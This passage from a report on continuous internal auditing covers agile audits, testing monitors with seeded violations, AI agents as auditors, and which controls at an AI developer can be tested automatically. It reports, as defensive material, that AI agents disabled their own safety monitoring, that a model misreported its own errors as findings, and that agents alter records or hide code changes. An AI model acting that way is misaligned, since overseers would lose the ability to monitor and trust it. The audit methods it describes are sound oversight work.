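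Other figures come from consultants' accounts of their clients. Deloitte reports that one chief audit executive cut the time between the end of fieldwork and the report from months to days. Centric Consulting's *An Agile Approach to Internal Auditing* reports that the time spent per audit cycle fell by nearly 35 percent over a year in a Fortune 500 company's IT risk and compliance department, which is normally part of the second line. Neither account has a comparison group, so we can't separate the effect of agile methods from that of new software, easier audits or extra staff.

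Alexiou comes closest to a direct comparison. When the company announced the audit, one auditor requested a sample of billing data and immediately began writing software to check it. An outside company with the same assignment took three times as long and concluded that the data was not good enough for its software. But the auditor had years of experience with the billing systems, so the early start may explain only part of the difference.

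A fair test would randomly assign similar engagements to sprints or the traditional method. It could measure the time to the first confirmed finding and to the final report, the hours auditors and engineers spent, and how many findings later proved wrong. Without such a test, a chief audit executive can reasonably expect sprints to deliver some results earlier, but should not promise the board cheaper or better audits.

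### Four ways it goes wrong

The most common complaint is that auditors adopt the meetings and change little else. They meet every morning, but they can't drop an unimportant test or pursue an unexpected result without reopening the whole plan. It is useful to ask what the team has the authority to change. The payments auditors needed permission to replace a test within a day or so, and they could have agreed on it in advance with the chief audit executive. According to ISACA's *Is Agile Auditing a Sure Thing for Internal Audit*, auditors should still get approval from audit management when they adjust the scope. The usual reply to the complaint, that agile is a mindset, is less useful because any failure can be put down to the wrong mindset. Deloitte's *Infusing Agile in Internal Audit* attributes failed attempts to treating agile as a process, and describes an insurer that stopped working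 in sprints but still delivered its audits in pieces.

The method can also tire the people being audited, because each change of direction may require another interview or set of records. ISACA advises auditors to explain how the extra time will benefit the audit. Alexiou replies that busy people find it easier to discuss one finding at a time than to set aside an afternoon for all of them. That may be true of a single audit, but explaining the extra time does not reduce the hours engineers spend on it. Auditors could agree on a limit for each sprint, such as six hours of engineers' time, and take as much evidence as possible from existing records.

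Some teams keep poor records because they think agile methods do away with documentation. KPMG calls this a misunderstanding, and Alexiou says auditors should document what they did instead of writing a long plan of what they intend to do. This works if they write it down as they go. An auditor who leaves the first sprint's records until week six may no longer remember why the team dismissed an exception.

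Auditors may grow too close to the team they are auditing, and this is the hardest failure to detect. The IIA's summary contrasts the traditional arm's-length relationship with a collaborative one, and lists fewer disagreements among the benefits. Fewer disagreements could mean that engineers corrected factual errors early, or that auditors softened their findings to avoid conflict. Wilhelm describes a case study of DBS in which a sprint team had only one auditor besides the Scrum master and product owner, and its other members included project managers from the business.

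DBS says in KPMG's guide that auditors work with the business to identify risks, but internal audit alone decides the scope. Under the Standards, auditors who cannot agree with management on a result do not have to change it without a valid reason. Auditors can still soften a finding, however, even when they control the scope. They can let engineers supply facts and challenge errors while choosing the tests and deciding the ratings and conclusion themselves. If they also record every change to a finding after a sprint review, including the reason and who asked for it, the chief audit executive can check whether findings changed because of new evidence or because someone objected.

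## Checking the monitors and AI auditors

Auditors who work closely with engineers soon learn how well the engineers monitor their own controls, and relying on that monitoring can save a lot of work. The IIA describes an inverse relationship in which auditors can do less continuous auditing where managers do more continuous monitoring. Part of the motive for relying on managers' monitoring is that boards and senior managers in many organizations are tired of overlapping, or seemingly overlapping, reviews by the three lines.

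Some of the hours saved should go into testing the monitoring. Suppose the invented bank's auditors spend 400 hours a year testing the approval rule. If the engineers set up a good nightly monitor, the auditors might cut their own tests to 100 hours and spend 150 on checking the monitor. The total falls to 250 hours, and the board still gets an independent view. (These figures are invented, as are all the bank's figures below.)

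A duplicate test can still catch improper changes that the first test misses. The bank makes 20 improper changes a month, or 240 a year. If the engineers' monitor, on its own, misses 10 percent of them, 24 a year go undetected. If the auditors' script also misses 10 percent, independently of the monitor, the two together miss only 1 percent, or two to three changes a year. But if both read the same incomplete log, they miss many of the same changes, and the script adds little. The auditors should therefore first drop the tests that share the engineers' data and logic, and keep those that use separate records.

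Auditors should check that management's monitoring is reliable before they scale back their own work, because doing less is justified only if the monitoring works. A manager who expects good monitoring to bring fewer audits also has a reason to make it look better than it is.

### What to test in a monitor

The bank's auditors could cover five areas when they test the engineers' nightly monitor.

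| Area | Question | Test at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the monitor examine every system the rule applies to? | Compare the systems it reads with the list of production systems, especially new ones |
| Access rights | Who can pause the monitor, change its results or close its alerts? | List the accounts and look for people who also release changes |
| Changes to rules | Who changed a limit or an exemption, and why? | Run last month's data through the old and new rules |
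| Treatment of alerts | Do people investigate alerts and fix the causes? | Trace a sample of closed alerts to the evidence and look for causes that return |
| Integrity of logs | Could someone alter or delete a record afterwards? | Try it in a test environment and compare the engineers' log with the auditors' copy |

The rerun in the third row takes little effort and is often informative. If the old rules flag 60 of last month's changes and the new rules flag only 25 of those, an auditor can read the 35 that the new rules no longer flag. They may all have been false alarms, or the engineers may have raised a limit to shorten their queue.

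For alerts, the IIA mentions management's commitment to fixing problems and keeping them fixed. A closed ticket is weak evidence of that commitment because someone can close alerts without investigating them, for example by closing 50 within two minutes on the last day of the quarter.

The IIA mentions blockchain as a way to prevent changes to audit trails, but the bank could use a simpler method. Each log entry could include a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so a changed entry would no longer match the hashes after it. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the system should also send the latest one to the auditors every hour. This reveals later changes, but it does not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it or that the system recorded everything. OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened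 internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), which is a reason to keep audit logs where the audited system cannot reach them.

### When the auditors built the monitor

Internal audit can lose its independence gradually. Suppose an auditor at the bank writes the nightly approval script, and the head of engineering asks for a copy of the results. The engineers find the results useful, so they never build their own monitor. A year later, the audit committee asks whether engineering monitors approvals effectively. The only monitor is the auditor's script, so the auditor would be judging their own work. Internal audit would also be running part of a control that belongs to management.

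The usual remedy is a handover. The IIA accepts that auditors may test a control first and then pass the ongoing monitoring to management, as long as the auditors do not end up owning it. At the bank, the auditors could set a date when the engineers take over the code, the alerts and all later changes, and the auditors lose the right to edit any of it. This settles who owns the monitor from then on, but the mistakes the auditors have already built in remain, and the person who made them is unlikely to notice them in a review.

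With separate teams, one auditor helps build the monitor and another tests it. The second auditor has less to defend and may question an assumption the first took for granted. But both report to the same chief audit executive, who may have promoted the project to the board. A three-person audit function may also have only one auditor who understands the release pipeline.

A cooling-off period temporarily bars the person who built a monitor from auditing it. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* presume that auditors lose objectivity when they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. At a company that rewrites its pipeline every few weeks, little of the original monitor may remain after a year. But if nobody has changed the code, the builder has as much reason to defend it then as on the first day.

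Outside review is the only one of these remedies that also covers the chief audit executive. It costs money, and the reviewer needs time to learn the system and permission to see sensitive records. The Standards require an outside assessment of the whole audit function at least once every five years. That is far too seldom for a script that changes every month, so the bank would have to commission a separate review.

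Internal audit should first hand over the monitor, because the other remedies do little good while internal audit still runs it. A large audit function can then assign a different auditor, and a small one should pay for an outside review of any monitor it built for a critical control.

Auditors can still work closely with engineers. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) draws on an argument by Michael Power, who studied the growth of auditing, that audits presuppose independence but work best when both sides cooperate. Auditors can advise on what a monitor should detect without writing the monitor or deciding which alerts to close.

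### Seeded violations

Auditors can measure how many violations a monitor misses by planting some, since a review of the code and access rights does not show this. These seeded violations are harmless breaches of the rule being monitored, such as an unapproved release that changes only a comment in the code. The auditors keep a confidential list of the seeded violations and later count how many the monitor flagged.

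Suppose the monitor catches all 59 of 59 independent seeds. If it really missed 5 percent of such cases, it would catch each one with a probability of 0.95, and all 59 with a probability of

0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485

A monitor with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to catch them all. The auditors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of such cases. With 58 seeds the probability would be 0.051, just too high. To rule out a miss rate of m, the auditors need

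n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

seeds, rounded up, and the monitor has to catch every one.

| Miss rate to rule out | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 95 percent means that fewer than one in 20 monitors that miss 5 percent or more would pass the test. It is not the probability that this monitor is good, which also depends on how good such monitors usually are.

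If the monitor misses one of the 59 seeds, the auditors cannot make the same claim. To allow for one miss, they would have needed to plan for 93 seeds. The auditors should fix the number of seeds and the pass mark before they start, because adding another 34 seeds only after seeing a miss makes a poor monitor more likely to pass. Under that policy, a monitor that misses 5 percent of cases would pass about 7.5 percent of the time.

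The seeds also have to differ from one another. A script with fixed rules will treat 59 copies of the same violation identically, so they amount to a single test. The bank's auditors should choose projects, authors, times of day and change sizes at random from the cases they want to draw conclusions about.

For the same reason, the result doesn't show how well the monitor catches kinds of violation the auditors did not seed. Suppose all 59 seeded violations are missing approvals, and the monitor catches every missing approval but never catches authors who approve their own changes through a second account. If these self-approvals make up 20 percent of real violations, the monitor misses at least that share, four times the rate the test seemed to rule out. The share may also grow, because anyone who breaks the rule on purpose will prefer a method the monitor doesn't catch.

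The auditors could also seed second accounts, which would require another 59 cases, but seeds cannot cover methods the auditors have not thought of. To find more methods, they can study past incidents and ask an outside specialist who has not seen the existing seeds to try to get a change past the monitor.

Auditors can run seeds through a copy of the monitor or through the live pipeline. A copy is safer, and the script can process thousands of seeds in minutes. Live seeds also test how engineers respond to alerts. If the monitor flags all 59 seeds but engineers close nine of the tickets without looking into them, the problem is in the response. A senior manager outside the release team should approve live seeds in advance, and the auditors should remove them afterwards and leave them out of the figures for the board. The confidential list of seeds also prevents an engineer from passing off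 a real violation as part of the test.

The same exercise gives a rough estimate of how many real violations remain undetected. If the monitor catches 54 of 60 seeded violations, or 90 percent, and 18 real ones in the same period, there were probably about 18/0.9 = 20 real violations, of which two remain undetected. This assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as seeded ones. Violations that people hide are harder to catch, so two is more likely to be too low than too high.

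### Where the checking can stop

The auditors' tests can fail too. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) describe a kind of infinite regress. If companies use automated systems to audit AI because AI is opaque and unpredictable, those systems may be opaque and unpredictable too. They would then need auditing, as would whatever audits them.

In practice, the benefit of another layer soon runs out. Suppose each check catches 90 percent of the failures that reach it, but 2 percent of all failures have a cause that none of the checks can detect, such as a gap in the log they all read. One check then misses

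0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8 percent

Adding a second check cuts the miss rate by almost nine percentage points, to about 3 percent. A third cuts it to 2.1 percent and a fourth to 2.01 percent. After two checks, the bank would gain more from closing the gap in the log than from building a third script that reads it.

As a practical rule, another check is worth adding if it uses different data, a different method or different people from the existing checks. Otherwise, the money is better spent on fixing the weakness that the existing checks share.

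The last check should also be simple enough for a person to carry out and explain. Minkkinen and colleagues recommend keeping continuous auditing systems relatively simple and transparent, so that they are easier to check than the AI they audit. An auditor can trace 25 deployments by hand, from the production server back to the approval, and compare the results with the script's. This would not reveal a rare error, but it would show whether the script does roughly what the auditors think it does.

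Even a careful hand check convinces only people who trust the person who did it. Minkkinen and colleagues cite work by Metcalf and others on impact assessments, where each justification likewise needs another, without end. Metcalf and others argue that the chain ends in a forum to which the assessor is legitimately accountable. In a company, this could be the audit committee, provided that its members ask how the auditors know their tests work and can order an outside review if the answer doesn't satisfy them.

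Minkkinen and colleagues also suggest certifying continuous auditing products. A certificate would save each company from examining the same software, but companies would have to trust the certifier, and the certificate would not show whether the bank had connected the product to the right logs. Mökander draws a similar lesson from workplace safety, where an audit is no stronger than the institutions behind it. Organizations such as the British Safety Council certify safety auditors, but in 2023 Mökander saw no equally rigorous system for AI audits.

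For the approval rule, the bank could stop at four levels of checking: the engineers' monitor, the auditors' separate script, a twice-yearly test with seeds and hand-traced deployments, and an annual outside review reported to the audit committee. It should reconsider that limit if the monitor misses a seed or a customer finds a failure that every level missed.

### AI agents as auditors

A script can confirm that a reviewer approved a change but not that the change was sound. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can read the code and look for errors the reviewer should have caught. It could read all 10,000 of the bank's monthly changes, whereas an auditor might read 25.

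An AI auditor's behavior is less stable than a script's. It may find an error on one run and miss it on the next. The supplier can also replace the underlying model without changing its name, so last month's tests may have been run on a different model.

In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to deal with this. They observe that an agent whose findings can block a release has become a control. At the bank, engineering should therefore own such an agent and internal audit should test it.

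Their system separates the evidence about the agent, the company's policy on when to rely on it, and the program that combines the two into a verdict. It arranges the assessment as a tree, with the claim that the agent is fit for use at the top, objectives and risks below it, and individual tests at the bottom. Before using any evidence, the system checks that it is recent and intact and comes from the model, prompt, code repository and other settings now in use. It then averages the results of each test and combines these averages up the tree with weights that the policy sets.

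In an invented example, an agent scores 0.9 for detecting errors, 1.0 for availability and 0.5 for cost, with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Its overall score is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85

The agent passes with an exception for cost if the policy requires 0.8 overall and 0.6 on each test, but it fails despite its average if the policy makes the cost test mandatory. If required evidence is missing or out of date, the verdict is "inconclusive", and the policy determines whether to hold the release or allow it with a recorded exception.

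The researchers tried this on RepoAudit, an existing agent that searches code for bugs. They ran it 40 times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, on a small benchmark of bugs in which a program tries to use a value that does not exist. They kept the evidence from all 80 runs, then changed the policy or the model and measured how long a new verdict took against a five-second limit they had set in advance.

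After a policy change, a single verdict took at most 1.1 milliseconds in three trials. Updating 1,000 verdicts took at most 1.62 seconds in 30 trials on one worker process. The verdicts also changed as they should. A stricter policy turned a pass with exceptions into a failure on the same evidence. When the researchers switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the system rejected the old evidence and returned "inconclusive".

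So a company can check whether its evidence about an AI auditor still applies without delaying a release. The timings exclude the slow part, rerunning the agent to get new evidence, and the 1,000 cases were copies of a single set of records on one computer. Lupo and colleagues also did not test how accurately RepoAudit finds bugs. If the tests behind an inaccurate agent's verdict used wrong answers, their system would still keep that verdict up to date.

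The bank needs new evidence each time it changes its agent's model. If it did so every six weeks, it would have to run 59 seeded cases about nine times a year, or 531 cases a year, for every kind of error it wants to rule out at the 5 percent level.

The best recent evidence on the quality of agents' work comes from Epoch AI, which gave leading models its own routine tasks and graded their work as it would grade its staff's. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment.

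One of the errors would be serious in an audit. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent that made the same mistake at the bank might report a broken data feed as hundreds of missing approvals.

In a second round in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

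Models can also be biased toward their own output. AI now writes much of the code that companies release, so an AI auditor may be reviewing code that the same model wrote.

Researchers had noticed models' tendency to favor their own output in much older models. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* had models score news summaries from one to five, and found that GPT-4 recognized its own text much better than two weaker models recognized theirs. A model that scores its own summaries higher is not necessarily biased, because they may be better. But where there is a bias, companies cannot count on more capable models to remove it. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

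The obvious precaution is to audit one developer's model with another's and to hide who wrote the work. A different product name is not enough, because two products may be built on the same model. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research newsletter, describes an experiment on models with one of two planted quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. Researchers built two tools that put a model's internal signals into words, each based on a model with a different quirk. Each tool missed the quirk of the model it was based on and detected the other one. The experiment shows that an auditor can inherit a flaw from the model it is based on and then fail to detect it, but two planted quirks cannot show how common this is in commercial models.

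The bank could start by having an AI agent from another developer read every change and pass suspected errors to an auditor, who would confirm each one before it became a finding. The auditor should also read a random sample of the changes the agent cleared. If the sample contains 59 changes and all are sound, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the cleared changes are faulty. If the agent clears 10,000 changes a month, almost 500 could still be faulty. That may be acceptable for changes to the color of a button, but a competent person should still read every change to code that moves customers' money.

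## How these methods have performed in companies and government

Most of what researchers know about continuous auditing comes from small experiments and from organizations' accounts of their own programs. Participants in an experiment have little at stake, although the experiment can isolate a cause. Organizations describe real systems but seldom show what would have happened without them. The richest data are about review by a second person, a control like the bank's approval rule, at a software company where the average developer came to produce twice as many code changes.

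### A retracted experiment

Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008), in *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, described an experiment in which 72 experienced corporate managers made decisions under periodic or continuous monitoring, with bonuses tied to short-term or long-term results. They reported that under continuous monitoring, managers with short-term bonuses manipulated earnings less, but managers in general were less willing to continue risky projects that were still viable.

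The journal retracted the article in 2015, so these results are not reliable evidence. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), Bentley University concluded that Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers and might have destroyed evidence. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more papers, citing the pattern of misconduct and the co-authors' inability to produce the original data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. It found no evidence that the co-authors knew of the misconduct. Through a lawyer, Hunton maintained that the data in another of the retracted papers were valid. Retraction Watch also lists a related 2010 paper, *Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect*, among the retractions.

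The retracted article's claim may still be true. Managers who must explain every setback may well avoid worthwhile risks, and engineers may postpone a useful change if every exception reaches a senior manager. A chief audit executive could look for this by comparing how often teams postpone releases before and after the automated tests begin.

### Whether frequent tests deter misconduct

In *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, Gonzalez (2012) ran two experiments in which participants had repeated chances to gain from fraud. Continuous auditing reduced the opportunity participants saw for fraud more than periodic auditing did when the chance of detection was high, but it was less effective than periodic auditing when the chance was low.

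One explanation is that frequent results let people learn how weak the test is. Suppose an engineer at the invented bank skips approval five times, and the nightly monitor catches only 10 percent of such releases. The chance that it misses all five is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

The engineer would probably know within a week that the monitor misses many violations. If an annual audit were equally weak, the engineer would hear nothing for months and might assume the auditors were about to find out. A monitor that catches 90 percent of violations would probably stop the engineer after one attempt. This is a reason to measure a monitor's miss rate with seeded violations before telling the people it covers that it is running.

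The experiments changed participants' perceptions, but Gonzalez found no corresponding difference in how often they committed fraud. Gonzalez suggests that the instructions' neutral wording, which avoided words like "fraud" and "dishonesty", made cheating easier to justify. Barr-Pulliam (2019) reports in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* that two later experiments did find effects on behavior. Gonzalez and Hoffman (2017) found that managers became more likely to commit fraud in areas where the continuous audit was a weak deterrent. These mixed results make the effect on behavior less certain than the effect on perceptions.

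How auditors deliver bad news may also matter. In the 2012 experiments, participants felt somewhat more uncomfortable when a person told them about an audit finding face to face than when a computer did. They saw the same opportunity for fraud whether a person or a computer had detected it. Gonzalez and Hoffman (2018) reported the least fraud when a computerized system found the discrepancy and a person then raised it face to face. For the bank, this suggests that an auditor should visit a team with repeated exceptions rather than leave everything to automatic tickets. A visit would take little effort, and the case for it does not depend on the exact size of the effect.

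### How continuous auditing affects the auditors

Barr-Pulliam studied 188 practicing internal auditors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each read about a divisional vice president at a fictional manufacturer who would lose an annual bonus unless the division's profit rose. The auditors rated from 1 to 10 how likely the vice president was to manipulate the figures, and said whether they would report any manipulation they discovered.

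In an experiment with auditors, Barr-Pulliam randomly varied whether the audit function audited each division continuously or once every three years, and whether it separated its assurance work from its consulting work. The auditors thought manipulation least likely when the function audited continuously and separated the two kinds of work. Separating the work also made them more likely to report manipulation.

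Continuous auditing made auditors more willing to report manipulation that changed the business itself, such as putting off spending to raise the current year's profit. It had no significant effect on their willingness to report when a vice president adjusted accounting estimates instead.

These results are causal because the auditors were randomly assigned the descriptions they read, but they cover only auditors' beliefs and intentions. They can't show that real vice presidents behave better under continuous auditing. The contrast between the descriptions was also extreme, so a company that already audits every quarter would probably gain less from continuous auditing than one that audits every three years.

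In Barr-Pulliam's experiment, continuous auditing made auditors think manipulation was less likely, and auditors who thought it less likely were also less likely to report it. Auditors who trust their automated tests may therefore become less suspicious, which could cancel part of the benefit of continuous auditing. The link between suspicion and reporting is only a correlation, because Barr-Pulliam assigned the audit schedule but not the auditors' suspicions.

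Barr-Pulliam reviews older experiments that bear on whether auditors can fairly judge a monitor they built. Plumlee (1985) had internal auditors design a control system and then review either their own design or someone else's. Those who reviewed their own thought the controls were stronger and the malfunctions less serious. Church and Schneider (1992) found no significant effect of earlier design work on later audit work. Brody and Kaplan (1996) found that auditors who had made an initial budget decision stood by it when new information called for a change. On balance, this evidence favors having a different auditor test the monitor, even when the builder is honest and careful.

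### What the correlations can and cannot show

Barr-Pulliam cites studies of company records that associate stronger internal audit functions with less earnings manipulation and fewer material weaknesses, which are serious gaps in a company's financial controls. These are correlations, and a well-run company may simply have both good auditors and good controls. A company that adds an automated test may even report more weaknesses in the first year, because its improved auditing has found ones that were already there.

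Malaescu and Sutton (2015), as summarized by Barr-Pulliam, found that external auditors relied more on internal auditors' work when the internal auditors used continuous auditing. External audit hours were also lower, provided that the company had reported no material weakness the year before. Fewer hours reduce fees, but greater reliance doesn't show that the internal auditors' work is accurate, because an external auditor could rely on a nightly script that misses every change approved by the person who made it.

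A company with many divisions could produce better evidence by introducing an automated test in a few divisions at a time, in random order. During the several months when only some divisions had the test, auditors could use the same manual check in divisions with and without it to measure how often the control failed, how long each failure lasted and how many hours the work took. Managers would have little reason to object to the order, since every division would eventually get the test.

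### Programs in practice

Metcash, an Australian wholesaler, built one of the larger documented programs. By 2013 it had more than 80 automated monitoring applications that ran daily, weekly or monthly across most of the business, according to the *Detailed Program* (2013) of 29WCARS, a continuous auditing symposium in Brisbane. Staff tracked each exception until it was resolved, then analyzed the results. The same software supplied key risk figures to executives' iPads.

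Running so many tests is a maintenance problem in itself, and Metcash listed a reliable environment among its challenges. If each of 80 tests had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking in a given month (an invented rate), the chance that at least one broke would be

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55 percent

Metcash would then have had a broken test in more than half of months, and a broken test can look the same as one that found no problems.

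Glen Laslett, who managed the program at Metcash, co-wrote the case study *Continuous auditing and monitoring in practice* (Hardy and Laslett, 2015). He knew the program in detail but had a stake in how it was portrayed. The number of applications also measures effort rather than results. A board deciding whether to copy Metcash would want to know how many serious problems the tests found before anyone else did, and how much the tests cost to run.

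*Driving faster decisions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) describes how Hewlett-Packard's program began. Managers had become concerned about how many manual accounting entries staff were making, so internal audit created a dashboard to evaluate the entries continuously. Starting with a concern that managers have raised avoids a common difficulty, because the people who must act on the results have already said they want them.

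In government, the data analytics team in Queensland Health's internal audit unit ran scripts overnight and had reports ready for business units the next morning. The unit's auditors concentrated on master files, the standing records that many transactions use, because they found that errors there were often the root cause of faulty or fraudulent transactions. For example, a wrong bank account number in a supplier's record can misdirect every payment to that supplier. In a release pipeline, the lists of approvers and exempt projects are similar master records, so one bad entry can cause dozens of exceptions.

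Several business units came to rely on the audit unit's reports, which suggests that the reports were useful. But if those business units had no checks of their own, the auditors were doing part of management's monitoring, as in the example of the invented bank.

### Why projects stall

A KPMG survey of organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa found that most understood the benefits of continuous auditing and monitoring, but adoption was still low. KPMG attributed this to hesitation rather than opposition. The results appeared in Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)* in 2013, so they are weak evidence of adoption now.

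*The Messy Matters of Continuous Assurance*, a comparison of six Australian organizations, describes the work as many-sided and messy. Its preliminary findings, presented at the Brisbane symposium, listed obstacles such as untidy data, complicated IT systems and uncertainty about what information people needed. Projects also required a strong business case and support from senior managers. Metcash named similar difficulties, including staffing, political support and gathering data.

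Senior managers want proof of savings before they pay for clean data, but auditors can't measure the savings until they have the data. The auditors can get around this by starting with one control whose records are already in good order, such as the bank's approval rule. Before switching on the script, they should record how many hours the manual test takes and how old its evidence is when the board sees it. They will need those figures to show later that the script improved anything.

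### When code changes outgrow human review

Most of these programs tested financial records, which change more slowly than software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to a software company's reviews when its engineers began producing far more code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the product) per engineer within 12 months.

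The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then removed the change seen over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. In a hypothetical example, if a developer's output rises by 30 percent and those colleagues' output rises by 10 percent, the estimated gain is 1.3/1.1, or about 18 percent. This method removes the effect of anything that influences everyone at once, such as pressure from the new target.

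He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12 percent came when the developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The doubling did occur, but AI's exact share of it is uncertain.

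The effect on review matters more to an auditor than the cause. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The table applies the human review shares to every 100 pull requests that the company handled in early 2025.

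| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

#### Would an audit have noticed?

Automated review overtook human review soon after the June 2025 announcement. An annual audit could easily have missed the shift as it happened, because an auditor who tested reviews that spring and returned a year later would have found a different control in place.

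If the bank's written rule required a human approver, the nightly script would have flagged a growing number of exceptions within days, but if the rule accepted approval from an automated reviewer, the script could have reported full compliance throughout. The bank's policy should therefore state which changes need a person's approval, and the auditors should treat any change to that part of the policy as a change to the control.

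Even requiring a human approver would not reveal the growth in reviews without comments. A reviewer who leaves no comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong, but the share of changes with a written comment is still an easy indicator to track. At 10,000 changes a month, a share of 39 percent would normally vary by chance by only about one percentage point either way. If the fall from 39 to 21 percent were spread evenly over a year, it would stand out within about two months. The auditors could then read a sample of the uncommented changes to check whether the reviewers had missed anything.

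It is harder to say whether anyone would have acted. The company measured success by merged pull requests, and by that measure it was doing well. Fewer review comments would give managers in that position little reason to slow down. Internal audit could take the figures to the board, which would have to decide how much human review to pay for.

He and colleagues found that the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. Automated reviewers may catch many of the errors that people used to catch, and the board might reasonably decide that less human review was enough. But if the share stayed flat while the volume of changes tripled, the number of reversed changes roughly tripled too.

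Reversals are also a poor guide to rare, severe failures. Suppose one change in 10,000 causes serious harm and weaker review doubles the rate to two. The share of faulty changes would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in a chart of reversals. The auditors would need to test reviews of the most dangerous code directly, for example by planting errors in a test copy of the code and counting how many the reviewers catch.

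#### Resetting the audit schedule

The company's experience also affects when auditors should test. Under the earlier cost formula, the best interval varies with the inverse square root of the failure rate. If each change carries the same small risk of breaking a control, 3.1 times as many changes would cut the 82-day interval in the earlier example to

82/√3.1 ≈ 47 days

A trigger based on the number of changes would only partly adjust by itself, because the median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. A test after every 100 changes would therefore cover more new code than before, so the auditors should also count changed lines, at least for critical systems.

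After developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A bank with a similar pattern should shorten audit intervals more for newer products than for older systems. It could keep the current schedule for its old payment system until changes there become more frequent, and use the audit hours for newer products instead.

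Managers showed the largest gain, about 86 percent, which He and colleagues think may reflect managers who had written little code before. Code written by managers could weaken an approval rule even when everyone follows it, because an engineer may hesitate to reject a change written by the person who decides their pay. The bank's script could use the staff directory it already reads to flag every change that a manager wrote and a direct report approved. The auditors could then ask someone outside the team to review those changes again.

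## Which controls at an AI developer can be tested continuously

The invented bank can test its approval rule every night because the rule is clear and every release leaves a record. An AI developer has some controls like that, but others depend on expert judgment, such as deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. An auditor can ask four questions about any control to find out whether an automated test would work:

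1. Is the rule written precisely? A script can check that two named managers approved a release, but not that management gave it "appropriate attention".
2. Is every relevant event logged? A script can't flag an event that left no record.
3. Is the log beyond the audited team's power to alter? If not, the team can fix the record instead of the problem.
4. Does passing the automated test show that the control achieved its purpose? A signature shows that someone signed a form, but they may not have read it.

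A company can usually make a vague rule precise, fill a gap in a log or copy the log somewhere safe. But if passing the test is weak evidence that the control achieved its purpose, better software seldom helps, and a person has to examine the control.

At an AI developer, the audited team includes the AI agents that work for it, since an agent using an engineer's account can edit anything the engineer can. In case studies of misbehaving agents, Anthropic lists altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript among the failures that developers could learn to measure.

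### Six controls

The table applies the questions to six controls. The answers are judgments about a typical developer, not findings about a particular company.

| Control | Precise rule? | Complete log? | Log out of the team's reach? | Does a pass show the purpose was met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off before release | Yes, once the policy defines "release" | Yes | Yes, with a separate copy | Mostly |
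| Access to unreleased models | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with a separate copy | Mostly |
| Coverage of usage monitoring | Yes | Only with an independent count | Yes, with a separate copy | Yes for coverage, no for accuracy |
| Changes to safeguard settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a separate copy | Mostly |
| Validity of dangerous-capability evaluations | Only in part | Only in part | Yes, with a separate copy | No |
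| Decision that remaining risk is acceptable | Rarely | Only in part | Yes, with a separate copy | No |

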